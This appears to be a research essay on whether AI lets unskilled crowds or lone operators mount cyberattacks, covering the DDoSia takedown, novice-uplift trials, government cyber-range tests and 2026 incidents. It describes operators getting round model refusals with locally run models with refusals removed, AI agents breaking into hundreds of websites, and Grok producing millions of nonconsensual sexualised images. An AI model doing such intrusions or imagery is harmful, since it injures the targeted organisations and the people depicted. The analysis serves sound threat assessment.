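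The group's organisers recovered quickly. On Telegram they told followers not to believe "all this nonsense of foreign special services", according to Recorded Future. Clowser, who presented the company's later findings, reports that new control servers, which send instructions to volunteers' computers, came online the day the operation ended. Even before Eastwood, these servers lasted only nine days on average. Censys' *Investigating the Infrastructure Behind DDoSia's Attacks*, which draws on monitoring since the network re-formed, describes an average of six control servers running at any one time, also short-lived. Seizing them therefore does little more than make the organisers replace them early.

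The news outlet Vot Tak and the researchers at RKS.Global have the best figures on what happened next. They counted the attack commands that the organisers sent to volunteers' devices, and found 56,231 in the eight months before Eastwood and 61,666 in the eight months after. The Moscow Times also gives monthly averages of about 6,300 before and 7,708 after. These figures imply quite different increases:

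- **From the totals:** 61,666 ÷ 56,231 ≈ 1.10, a rise of 10%
- **From the monthly averages:** 7,708 ÷ 6,300 ≈ 1.22, a rise of 22%

The later average is correct, since 61,666 commands over eight months is 7,708 a month. The earlier average does not match its total, since 56,231 commands over eight months is 7,029 a month. The Insider, an independent Russian news outlet, reports that the data go back to 2023 and that the hackers sent about 6,300 commands a month "before July 2025". The earlier average therefore probably covers the whole period from 2023, while the total covers only the last eight months of it. Comparing the two eight-month totals is fairer and gives a rise of about 10%.

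If the average since 2023 was 6,300 and the last eight months averaged 7,029, the organisers were already sending more commands before the police acted. The further rise may have continued that trend, so it is not evidence that Eastwood provoked more attacks overall. The group did, however, make Germany one of its main targets and called the attacks there revenge.

The count measures the commands that organisers sent, and they can send the same commands to 4,000 devices or to 400, so it can't show whether Eastwood frightened volunteers away. Several commands can also target the same victim. The 7,029 commands a month come to about 230 a day, or between four and five for each of the roughly 50 daily targets that Recorded Future counted. The organisers could raise the number by trying more methods against the same websites.

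Volunteers have personal keys, so investigators might have been able to use the seized servers to see how many of the people they warned took part again. The results published in July 2025 give the number of warnings but not how many recipients stopped. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that the police interrupted the organisers for days and did not reduce the number of attacks the organisers ordered over the following eight months.

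Other assessments of the operation are more favourable. CSIS's *How a Cyber Alliance Took Down Russian Cybercrime* calls it highly disruptive, "at least temporarily", but predicts that the group's remnants will regroup. Richard Hummel of NETSCOUT told Advanced Television that it had temporarily reduced the group's botnet activity. Leonid Yuldashev, a cybersecurity expert, told Vot Tak that such operations are useful because they can identify devices, expose internal communications and disrupt finances. These benefits could take years to lead to arrests, and longer to reduce the number of attacks.

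An arrest in Spain suggests that recruitment continued there even though Spanish police had carried out half of Eastwood's searches. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Un membre du groupe de hackers prorusses NoName057(16) arrêté en Espagne*, reports that officers in Burgos detained a 51-year-old former security guard on 17 November 2026. They suspect him of promoting NoName057(16) and steering recruits to its channels. Investigators also believe he was responsible for stickers put up in eight Spanish cities, which carried the group's symbols and a code linking to those channels.

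Police sources say the man had no particular computer skills. A campaign like this needs recruiters who can persuade others, and they may know no more about the software than the volunteers do. Officers found several guns, more than 5,000 cartridges and, according to *El País*, nearly 200 bladed weapons. He had allegedly called for violence against Ukrainians and the police. The Spanish authorities say they stopped the group from setting up its first physical cell. None of this has yet been proved in court, and one armed supporter is weak evidence that a group known for flooding websites has turned to violence. The case does show why police might take an interest in a recruiter even if the attacks he promotes do little damage.

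### What deters people

Better evidence on deterrence comes from DDoS-for-hire sites ("booters"). Police have repeatedly acted against them, and researchers can compare the number of attacks before and after these actions.

In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues examined five years of attack records. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. Attacks fell only briefly when the police closed a single booter, but broader action had a longer effect. After the FBI seized multiple sites at once in December 2018 and charged some of the people behind them, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

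A larger campaign that began in December 2022 had a shorter effect. Vu, Thomas and colleagues found in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) that the first wave of seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but for six weeks at most. A second wave did very little. Over half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, but their new addresses drew 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones.

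That loss of customers may explain why police did better against booters than against NoName057(16). After a seizure, a booter's customers have to find the new address and decide whether to trust it. DDoSia volunteers have already installed the program and follow the group on Telegram, so the organisers can move to new servers without losing touch with them. Closing the Telegram channel might therefore harm a volunteer campaign more than seizing its servers, though organisers can open another channel. Booter owners may also give up when the profit no longer justifies the trouble, while organisers backed by a government don't depend on profit.

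Warnings are much cheaper than raids. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements to tell people in the country who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign while attacks on American targets continued to rise. This was not a randomized experiment, so something else may explain the difference. But it is plausible that the advertisements worked, because many booter customers are teenagers who attack other players of online games and may not know that this is a crime.

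The advertisements reached people who were still deciding, whereas Eastwood's messages went to people who had already joined. The timing matters for DDoSia because its recruitment advertisements don't mention the law. A warning beside one would correct a false belief before the reader decides whether to join. A volunteer who has run the program for months without trouble has some reason to think the police are bluffing.

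Location limits both methods. NoName057(16)'s supporters are mainly Russian speakers, according to Help Net Security. A warning about German law may worry a sympathiser in Berlin or Madrid, but it is much less likely to worry someone in Russia who does not plan to travel. DDoS attacks are also illegal in Russia, but a volunteer there has little reason to expect the police to enforce that law when the target is a Danish town council.

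## Controlled experiments: what AI adds to an unskilled person

AI could make a volunteer campaign more dangerous by letting each novice do more, or by helping the organiser recruit more novices. Researchers have tested these effects in separate experiments, which seldom consider crowds.

### Novices with a chatbot

The most careful trial of what AI adds to a novice's abilities is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to work on five tasks, such as growing cells, which together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 were randomly chosen to use the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the usual safety filters, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.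 Nobody received instructions for the tasks, and the researchers blocked email and chat so that participants couldn't get help from other people.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on smaller measures. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded, and its members grew cells successfully about six days sooner. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI lowering that chance by about a quarter or more than doubling it.

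The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and novices presumably struggled to notice these errors. People in the AI group found the models less helpful as the weeks passed, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

An uplift of 1.4 would be modest for one person but could matter for a crowd. In the earlier example of 4,000 recruits who each attack a different company, it would raise the expected number of break-ins from 4 to 5.6. Trials of ordinary size can't detect changes like this when success is rare. Each of those recruits had a 0.1% chance of success. If AI doubled it to 0.2%, the crowd would make eight break-ins instead of four, but a trial with 153 people would most likely see no successes in either group. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

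n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 23,500

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The constant 7.84 gives researchers an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Nobody is likely to run a trial with 47,000 novice hackers, so this kind of uplift could be real and stay invisible to experiments on individuals.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found evidence that models of about the same generation helped novices with biology tasks on a computer. Part of the difficulty in the laboratory may therefore have been the manual work, though the two studies used different tasks and aren't directly comparable.

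It is hard to find a published trial that randomly assigns novices to hack with or without AI. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) comes fairly close. It uses data from a "capture the flag" competition, where contestants solve security puzzles, to study how performance changes with the amount of work they leave to the AI. But people who enter hacking competitions are probably keener and more knowledgeable than the typical low-skill attacker. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) looks at defence instead. Participants with little experience of network data became significantly better at recognising intrusions in it when they worked with an AI model. Recognising an attack is a different skill from carrying one out, but the result shows that AI can also help unskilled defenders.

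### When an agent does the work

The biology trial by Hong and colleagues tested AI as an adviser. Participants had to understand the advice, carry it out themselves, and often wait days to learn whether it had worked. An agent carries out the steps itself, and its user may not need to understand them. The trial is therefore weak evidence about novices who have agents.

The user still has to get the agent running, find a model that will not refuse the task, pay for it and choose a target. A novice may also be unable to tell whether the agent's reports of success are accurate.

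In November 2026 the Netherlands' National Cyber Security Centre published a test of ARTEX, the agent framework behind the FBI's warning. According to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026), the centre's researchers connected ARTEX to a Chinese model with its safety restrictions removed and told it to deface two targets on isolated machines. One was a training website with deliberate flaws, which ARTEX defaced in about a minute for less than €0.20. The other was a server running GitLab, which organisations use to store source code. The GitLab version was two months old and had publicly known weaknesses, and ARTEX took over the server in about 35 minutes for roughly €2.

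The centre measured the 35 minutes from when the exact version of GitLab was known, which ARTEX struggled to identify. The €2 covers only the charge for running the model. The centre calls its set-up simple, since it used one release of the tool, one model and two targets. It also says that existing security measures still work and that such tools have had mixed results in real attacks, sometimes finding creative ways around a defence and then doing something crude that leaves obvious traces.

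The people running this test were also security researchers. They installed the tool, chose a target with known weaknesses and could have spotted a false report of success. The test shows that the attack itself requires very little from someone who already has the tool working, but it doesn't show whether a complete beginner could have done what the researchers did.

### A harder target

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. The institute says its earlier ranges were small, had no defenders, and gave the model a foothold at the start. Their builders also planted weaknesses that led from one machine to the next. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one of these ranges, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

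The newest range, Zero Energy, has no planted attack route. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a business network whose design went through a security review, and models had to find their own way to compromise it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help, at a median cost of about $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though the institute thinks that more time or different prompting might have helped.

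The institute spent five months building the range and expected it to stay difficult for a while. It has had to revise its forecasts before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the institute had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that pace too.

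This reliability weakens one argument for a crowd. In the earlier best-shot example, thousands of people helped because each had only a tiny chance of success. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts on this range, which suggests that its true success rate there is at least 78%, since a lower rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. At 78%, two independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success, so the other 3,998 people add almost nothing. A crowd helps most when a model succeeds occasionally, and little when it never succeeds or nearly always does.

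Participants could still have a role in covering the cost of attacks. CrowdStrike regarded the budget for AI models as the main limit on scaling attacks. At ARTEX's €2 per attack, a thousand attacks would cost €2,000, which one person could pay. At Zero Energy's median of $168, they would cost $168,000, and an organiser might well want supporters to share the cost by lending their accounts.

Those accounts would not give them the model the institute tested, which ran with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with safeguards in place and reserves a more permissive version for approved security specialists. A crowd would have to get past the safeguards or use open-weight models. The AI Security Institute found that the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones had narrowed since 2025, when it was six to ten months. It cautioned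 that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

### What a prepared target leaves out

The institute set up Zero Energy incorrectly, which gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network, so the result is better evidence of their ability to move through a network than to get into one. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

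More importantly for crowds, Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff to notice an intruder and respond. The Dutch centre's isolated machines didn't test human defence either. Many small organisations have nobody monitoring their networks, so a range without defenders may resemble them quite well, but it is a poor guide to a bank.

Defenders who respond can turn a crowd's size against it. In the earlier best-shot example, 4,000 people each had a 0.1% chance of getting into one organisation, and together they had a 98% chance. Suppose now that they try one after another, and that each try also has a 10% chance of alerting staff who then shut everyone out. The chance that somebody gets in before that happens is

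0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 1%

The first few clumsy participants would usually ruin the attempt for everyone after them. These numbers are invented, and the assumption that one alert stops everybody is harsh, since staff may miss the alert or fix the wrong thing. But the calculation shows that the result depends heavily on something neither test measured. An organiser could reduce the problem by sending each participant to a different target, but would then lose the advantage of many tries at one organisation.

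The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test doesn't show the limit of what a model can do. That is true of the models' ability to find weaknesses. It is unclear whether they can also avoid detection, and break-ins outside the laboratory are better evidence on that question.

### Can AI recruit?

Organisers of floods are short of people, and hacking ability won't fix that, so the most relevant experiments here are about persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes, in which either an AI model or a person tried to change their mind. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who chatted with an AI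 about a neutral topic. They offered most of the human persuaders cash bonuses, and let the debaters among them choose the issues and research them beforehand.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
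| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI led because it could supply more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

A model that was only as persuasive as a good human recruiter would still be useful to an organiser, because it could hold thousands of conversations at once, while the recruiter can hold only a few. Past campaigns mostly sent everybody the same message and left any personal persuasion to friends and group chats.

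In the last experiment, which measured behaviour, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising company at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. If the same were true of recruitment, the effect would depend on how close the campaign already was to the number it needed. The flood in the earlier example needed about 20,000 recruits to have 2,000 active at once. An organiser who could recruit 4,000 people without AI would get 12,000 with it, and the website would stay up, but one who could recruit 7,000 would get 21,000, which would probably bring it down.

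There are good reasons to doubt that the effect would carry over to recruiting people for an attack. Giving to a children's charity is legal, takes a minute and has most people's approval, whereas joining an attack is a crime and may mean leaving a program running for weeks. The participants had also agreed to have a conversation, while a stranger on Telegram can ignore a recruiter's first message. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that a message has to reach people before they can accept it.

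Persuasiveness also varies by model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on a total of 19,145 people and found that the models were generally more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. However, an organiser may not be able to use the most persuasive model, because its developer may block it from recruiting people for a crime.

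None of these experiments measured whether people would commit a crime. Someone can agree that a bank has behaved badly without wanting to attack its website, and many people joined past campaigns for amusement or company, which an argument doesn't provide. AI might be more useful for answering a hesitant recruit's practical questions than for changing anyone's politics. It could also answer repeated questions about the risk of arrest with false reassurance, as Operation Payback's guides gave, in a private chat where nobody else could correct it.

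### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given many novices an agent each and measured what they achieved together. Adding up the results of individual trials can't replace such an experiment, because the sum treats the attempts as independent, which they may not be if everyone uses the same model. It also leaves out the help novices could give one another, which Hong and colleagues deliberately prevented, and the alarms they could set off.

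A useful experiment would put groups of, say, 50 novices on a simulated network with real defenders. Every group would have an organiser to direct it, but only some would have an AI agent for each member. The most informative comparison would be between the groups with AI and a single operator who gets the same budget for agents as a whole group. If the operator did as well as a group, the extra people would have added nothing to the attack except perhaps cover. If the groups did better, researchers could check whether they had found more varied routes into the network or noticed more of their agents' errors.

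The experiment would be expensive, mainly because it would have to pay so many participants. Members of a group affect one another, so each group counts as a single result, and 20 groups of 50 would take 1,000 participants for each condition. Fifty agent runs at Zero Energy's median cost would come to $8,400 per group, probably less than paying 50 people for several weeks. The experiment would need to last that long to show how many participants stayed involved after the novelty wore off, and whether agents kept working after their users stopped taking part.

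## Incidents: one person directing AI agents

Nobody has run that experiment, but several people who attacked organisations with AI agents in 2026 left records that researchers could access. These are the best evidence so far on whether someone with agents still needs help from other people.

### A hundred websites for $5,000

In September 2026 the Israeli company Gambit Security reported that it had recovered a criminal's server holding several agent frameworks, including a free one called Cairn. Operators control Cairn through a web page, so a researcher at the security company NorForge searched the internet for pages that operators had left open to anyone. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) describes more than 20 that probably belonged to criminals.

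As with other agent frameworks, the operator names a target and a goal, and the agents share what they find as they work. The operator can also add hints.

The most active operator, who wrote in Chinese, used 14 of these control pages. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that on 25 September the operator began sending agents against online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The instructions were under 100 Chinese characters long. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that running the models cost roughly $5,000.

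The success rate was therefore about

100 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 8%

Each attempt cost about $4 on average, and each success about $50, including the money spent on failures. The successful break-ins alone took about 2,300 hours of work, in a campaign that had lasted about three weeks, or 500 hours. On average, at least four or five attacks must have been running at once. One person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year to put in 2,300 hours, though a skilled person might need fewer hours.

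"Success" covers quite different results. *駭客用AI代理入侵網站，Cairn逾20個控制台曝露紀錄* (林, 2026) reports that NorForge spot-checked a task marked as complete and found the back door still working on the site of a large hardware supplier. Some tasks ended once the agents had confirmed a weakness, while in others the agents went on to seek lasting access. Reuters could not establish how much data the intruder took. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. Breaking into a company's website is often much less serious than breaking into its internal network.

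The cost is also uncertain. Fadda (2026), in *Dentro Cairn*, explains that Fagerland had no bills to check and inferred which models the operator used by looking at the agents' names. One name suggests that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so Anthropic's models may have done less of the work than the tool's name implies. The $5,000 figure also leaves out servers and the operator's time. Even if the true cost were five times as high, one person could pay it.

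### How skilled was the operator?

In one case, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported taking over the server through a subtle flaw. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, told Reuters that this was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was beyond people who run other people's tools without understanding them.

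That is little evidence of the operator's own ability. The instructions named preferred methods of attack, which a beginner might not know but could have copied or got from a chatbot. The target lists are better evidence. A typical task described the sites as real shops with a certain amount of traffic, and included the information that an automated browser had confirmed they took orders. Somebody had to set up that check and feed the results to 14 control pages. Fagerland refers to the operator as a group at one point, so it isn't certain that one person did all this.

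The case shows that an attack can require very little human effort per target, but not that a low-skill actor could have organised the campaign. The operator carelessly left the control pages open, but skilled people can be careless too.

### Three other operators

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied one person in Zhuhai, China, who directed an AI agent through Telegram messages. The operator went after more than 460 targets, some through the agent and some by hand. In the session that Unit 42 recovered, from May 2026, the agent looked for systems with a newly published flaw and found one, but could not get in. It then compared ten families of software, picked a more widely used product, sampled about 100 of the 25,209 Chinese systems running it, and found three with a vulnerable version. It failed there too, because the attack needed a form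 that worked without signing in, and the owners had required a login.

The agent did not fully compromise any target. The operator did all the confirmed damage manually, taking data from three organisations and gaining control of 11 other systems. The operator was a self-described security researcher who ran a service for tracking newly disclosed flaws. Unit 42 nevertheless concludes that the technical barrier to such attacks is low and falling. Its evidence supports this for finding targets, which took the agent minutes, but the break-ins in this campaign still depended on an expert.

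TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* analyses 200 session logs, covering about a month in March and April 2026, from a Russian-speaking operator known as "bandcampro". He used Google's Gemini to run a botnet of eight computers in a dental clinic. He typed requests in plain Russian, such as asking which machines were online, and the AI wrote and ran the code. He contributed 11% of the text in the logs, a weak measure of who did the work because AI models write at length.

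The six minutes in the title is how long the AI took to get a new control server running after the old one had firewall problems, but the botnet was not yet working again. When bandcampro came back from a break, none of the clinic's computers had connected, and the AI needed almost another hour to find the cause. All the machines were back two hours and forty minutes after the first instruction, which is still fast for someone who did none of the debugging. But he already had a botnet before this move, so the logs aren't evidence of a beginner building one from nothing. He also failed at some tasks. The AI refused to make a program that would spread by itself, and his attempt to enter a company using a victim's stolen passwords failed when the AI lost track of what it was doing.

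In the Acronis case, the lone operator, based in Taiwan, built a more elaborate system of twelve agents with different roles. The agents targeted hundreds of organisations and stole medical and personal data, with confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services. Commercial models helped to build the system but repeatedly refused to look for or exploit weaknesses, and some responded with requests for proof that the work was legal. The operator switched to locally run models with their refusals removed. These were less capable, made many mistakes, and produced more output than one person could handle. Because the operator had instructed the agents not to send questions, they skipped a Honduran military base that they had classified as outside their task.

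| Case | Operator's apparent skill | Human effort | Attempts | Successes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorForge and Reuters | Unknown, but could automate the choice of targets | Under 100 characters of instructions, plus preparation | Over 1,200 sites | Websites of over 100 companies | About $5,000 |
| Unit 42 | High | One known request to the agent, and manual attacks | Over 460 targets, by both methods | By agent, none; by hand, data from 3 organisations and control of 11 systems | Unknown |
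| TrendAI | Some experience | 11% of the text over a month | Unknown | Control of 8 computers in one clinic, and a few guessed passwords | Unknown |
| Acronis | High at building AI systems | Built and supervised 12 agents | Hundreds of organisations | Several confirmed breaches, total unknown | Unknown |

Only the NorForge case has both a count of attempts and a cost, so the figure of $50 per success rests on one campaign. Timing may explain some of the differences between the cases, since the agent that failed everywhere ran in May and the one that broke into a hundred websites ran in October. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the tools had "gotten meaningfully better" over about a year. The targets also differed, and small online shops are probably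 easier to break into than an arbitrary system that runs one particular product.

### Who gets caught

Most of these accounts come from companies that sell security products, and frightening cases are good advertising. This affects which cases the companies publish and how they describe them, although the facts can still be accurate, and Unit 42 reported plainly that the agent had failed. An operator who tries an agent framework, breaks into nothing and gives up is unlikely to appear in a report, so the published cases probably overstate how often such people succeed.

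The published cases also over-represent careless people. NorForge found its operators through open control pages. Unit 42 found its operator because the agent, following a request sent over Telegram, exposed the operator's entire home folder to the internet. Fagerland saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the Cairn pages but assumes that state hackers know how to secure theirs. The most capable operators may therefore be missing, in which case the published cases understate what agents can do for an expert.

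Other sources provide some evidence that large campaigns by agents also occur outside the cases found through open control pages, but nobody knows how common they are. Guru and colleagues could study banned accounts because Anthropic can see how people use its models, but their sample leaves out anyone who only used a model on their own computer. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case that investigators learned of because the victim called them in. The damage resembled about two weeks of work by several professional teams. The claim that AI agents did it comes partly from the attacker, who said so while negotiating and had a reason to want to seem formidable. GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet, followed an AI-run campaign that got into more than 223 systems running PaperCut, a program for managing printers, by the end of 1 September 2026. The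 attacking software also found and fixed one of its own bugs.

### Can ordinary security contain these attacks?

Several cybersecurity experts think fears about AI hacking are exaggerated. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) quotes Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who thinks it is bad reasoning to go from "AI can hack" to "AI can control everything". Anthropic's chief executive had warned that a swarm of agents could build a botnet able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the botnet would survive or escape the police. Matt Hartman, formerly of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said that companies can monitor agents, limit their permissions and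 detect unusual behaviour.

These experts were mainly discussing agents that had escaped from AI companies' own tests. Hartman's measures work when whoever runs the agent wants to control it, and a criminal doesn't. The broader claim that established security practice still works can be checked against the criminal cases.

Unit 42's case supports it, because a login requirement and a standard setting were enough to stop the agent. Most of the shops in the NorForge case also had not been breached by mid-October.

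AI agents had mixed results in a campaign against universities in East Asia. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports findings by Amazon, whose researchers had also come across an open Cairn page. An operator linked to China gave agents a list of addresses and told them to get control of the machines. At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours attacking a single server and then more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, all without success. They then found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program, and within about 11 minutes of starting to examine the program they could write files to the server.

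The passwords were not broken, and the failed attempts were easy to detect and went on for nearly a day, which gave the university plenty of time to notice. But the flaw was unknown, so no patch was available. To stop the attack, the university would have had to keep the program off the public internet or respond to the earlier attempts, and many organisations have nobody monitoring their systems at night.

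Security that works most of the time may also fail to discourage attackers when each attempt is so cheap. Suppose, with an invented figure, that access to an online shop is worth $500 to a criminal. At about $4 per attempt, the campaign covers the cost of the models as long as more than

$4.17 ÷ $500 ≈ 0.8%

of attempts succeed. Defenders would have to cut the observed success rate by nine-tenths to make the attacks unprofitable. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made the same general point to Forlini, saying that agents change "the economics of exploitation". The containment view is therefore convincing for a single well-run organisation, and for the fear that agents will seize the whole internet. It is less convincing for thousands of small businesses, since an attacker who fails at eleven shops can still profit from the twelfth.

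### What would a thousand participants add?

In these incidents agents replace specialists, which weakens the argument that an operator no longer needs a crowd because agents remove the need to find people. ThreatDown, a security company's blog, argues that the supply of skilled people used to limit how far criminal groups could grow. It quotes Anthropic's conclusion from a 2025 extortion case that one operator with AI can match "an entire cybercriminal team". In the 2011 Anonymous campaign, the comparable people were the 10 to 15 hackers who looked for a way to steal data, not the supporters who later flooded the site by opening a web page. Low-skill volunteers never did this kind of work, so an operator who breaks into websites with agents isn't replacing a crowd that earlier operators depended on.

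A crowd would still have to offer such an operator something, most obviously money. A thousand people giving $5 each could pay for the whole Cairn campaign again, but $5,000 is not hard for one person to get, especially by stealing it. In October 2026 someone used an AI agent to attack the coding platform OpenCode, and the intrusion cost some account holders as much as $1,700, according to Forlini. Three losses of that size would add up to more than the $5,000 needed for the campaign.

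Participants could also help review the results. The operator in Taiwan had more output than one person could read, and somebody with a hundred break-ins has to work out which ones are valuable. A thousand people could review that material quickly, but they would need to know enough to recognise a false report, and the operator would have to trust strangers with access worth stealing.

Trust is a serious problem because a mistake by any participant could expose the plan. Suppose that each of a thousand people runs their own agents and has a 1% chance of leaving a control page open. The chance that all of them avoid the mistake is

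0.99^1000 ≈ 0.004%

The instructions would almost certainly leak, and the targets probably would too. A single operator with the same habits would have a 99% chance of avoiding a leak.

Floods are different because they need traffic, which none of these operators was trying to produce. Agents could capture servers for a flood, giving organisers a source of traffic besides botnets and hired services. But the servers' owners might notice and shut the intruder out, whereas volunteers can keep their programs running.

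A thousand people each running a separate campaign could do far more damage. At the same cost and success rate, they would spend $5 million and break into 100,000 websites, although they would soon compete for the easiest targets. They would not need an organiser or a common cause. The Cairn pages already show this pattern on a small scale, with several apparently unconnected operators using the same free tool. One stole a large number of credit card details, and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

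## Incidents: crowds using AI

There are several cases in which many unskilled people did harm with AI at once, as would be expected if AI multiplies what a crowd can do. Few of them involve hacking, and in some nobody meant any harm. Three tests apply to each case: whether the harm depends on the size of the crowd, whether safeguards that assess one user at a time would miss it, and whether it calls for a different response.

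### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or without clothes. A user only had to write a request to Grok's account on X, and the chatbot posted the image publicly.

Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, whose company owns X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

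To estimate how many were sexualised, the reporters used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample and scaled up the result. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) made a separate count in early January.

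| | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million in 9 days |
| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% | None given |

The CCDH's figures appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*:

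12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

With a random sample that large, sampling error would change the 65% by less than one percentage point either way. The definition of "sexualised" affects the figure much more, since the CCDH included swimwear. The CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

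The CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Most of them probably had not. A doctoral researcher in Dublin collected a smaller sample of about 500 posts, and nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors, according to The Guardian.

Nobody organised this. Musk's post drew attention to the feature, and then each public image showed other users what Grok would do and how to ask for it. The Guardian reports that users also coached one another on prompts. This is close to Granovetter's model, except that the visible participants also taught others how to take part.

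Websites for making such images already existed, but on a much smaller scale. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums of its kind, which hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. At 200,000 images a day, Grok produced that many images in a little over five hours, though a fake video takes more work than a fake picture.

On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's public account to paying users, which cut the number of images considerably. About a week later, after several governments had opened investigations, it banned requests to that account for real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the app reportedly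 still undressed real people. Some of the abuse may therefore have moved to the app and website, where researchers couldn't count it.

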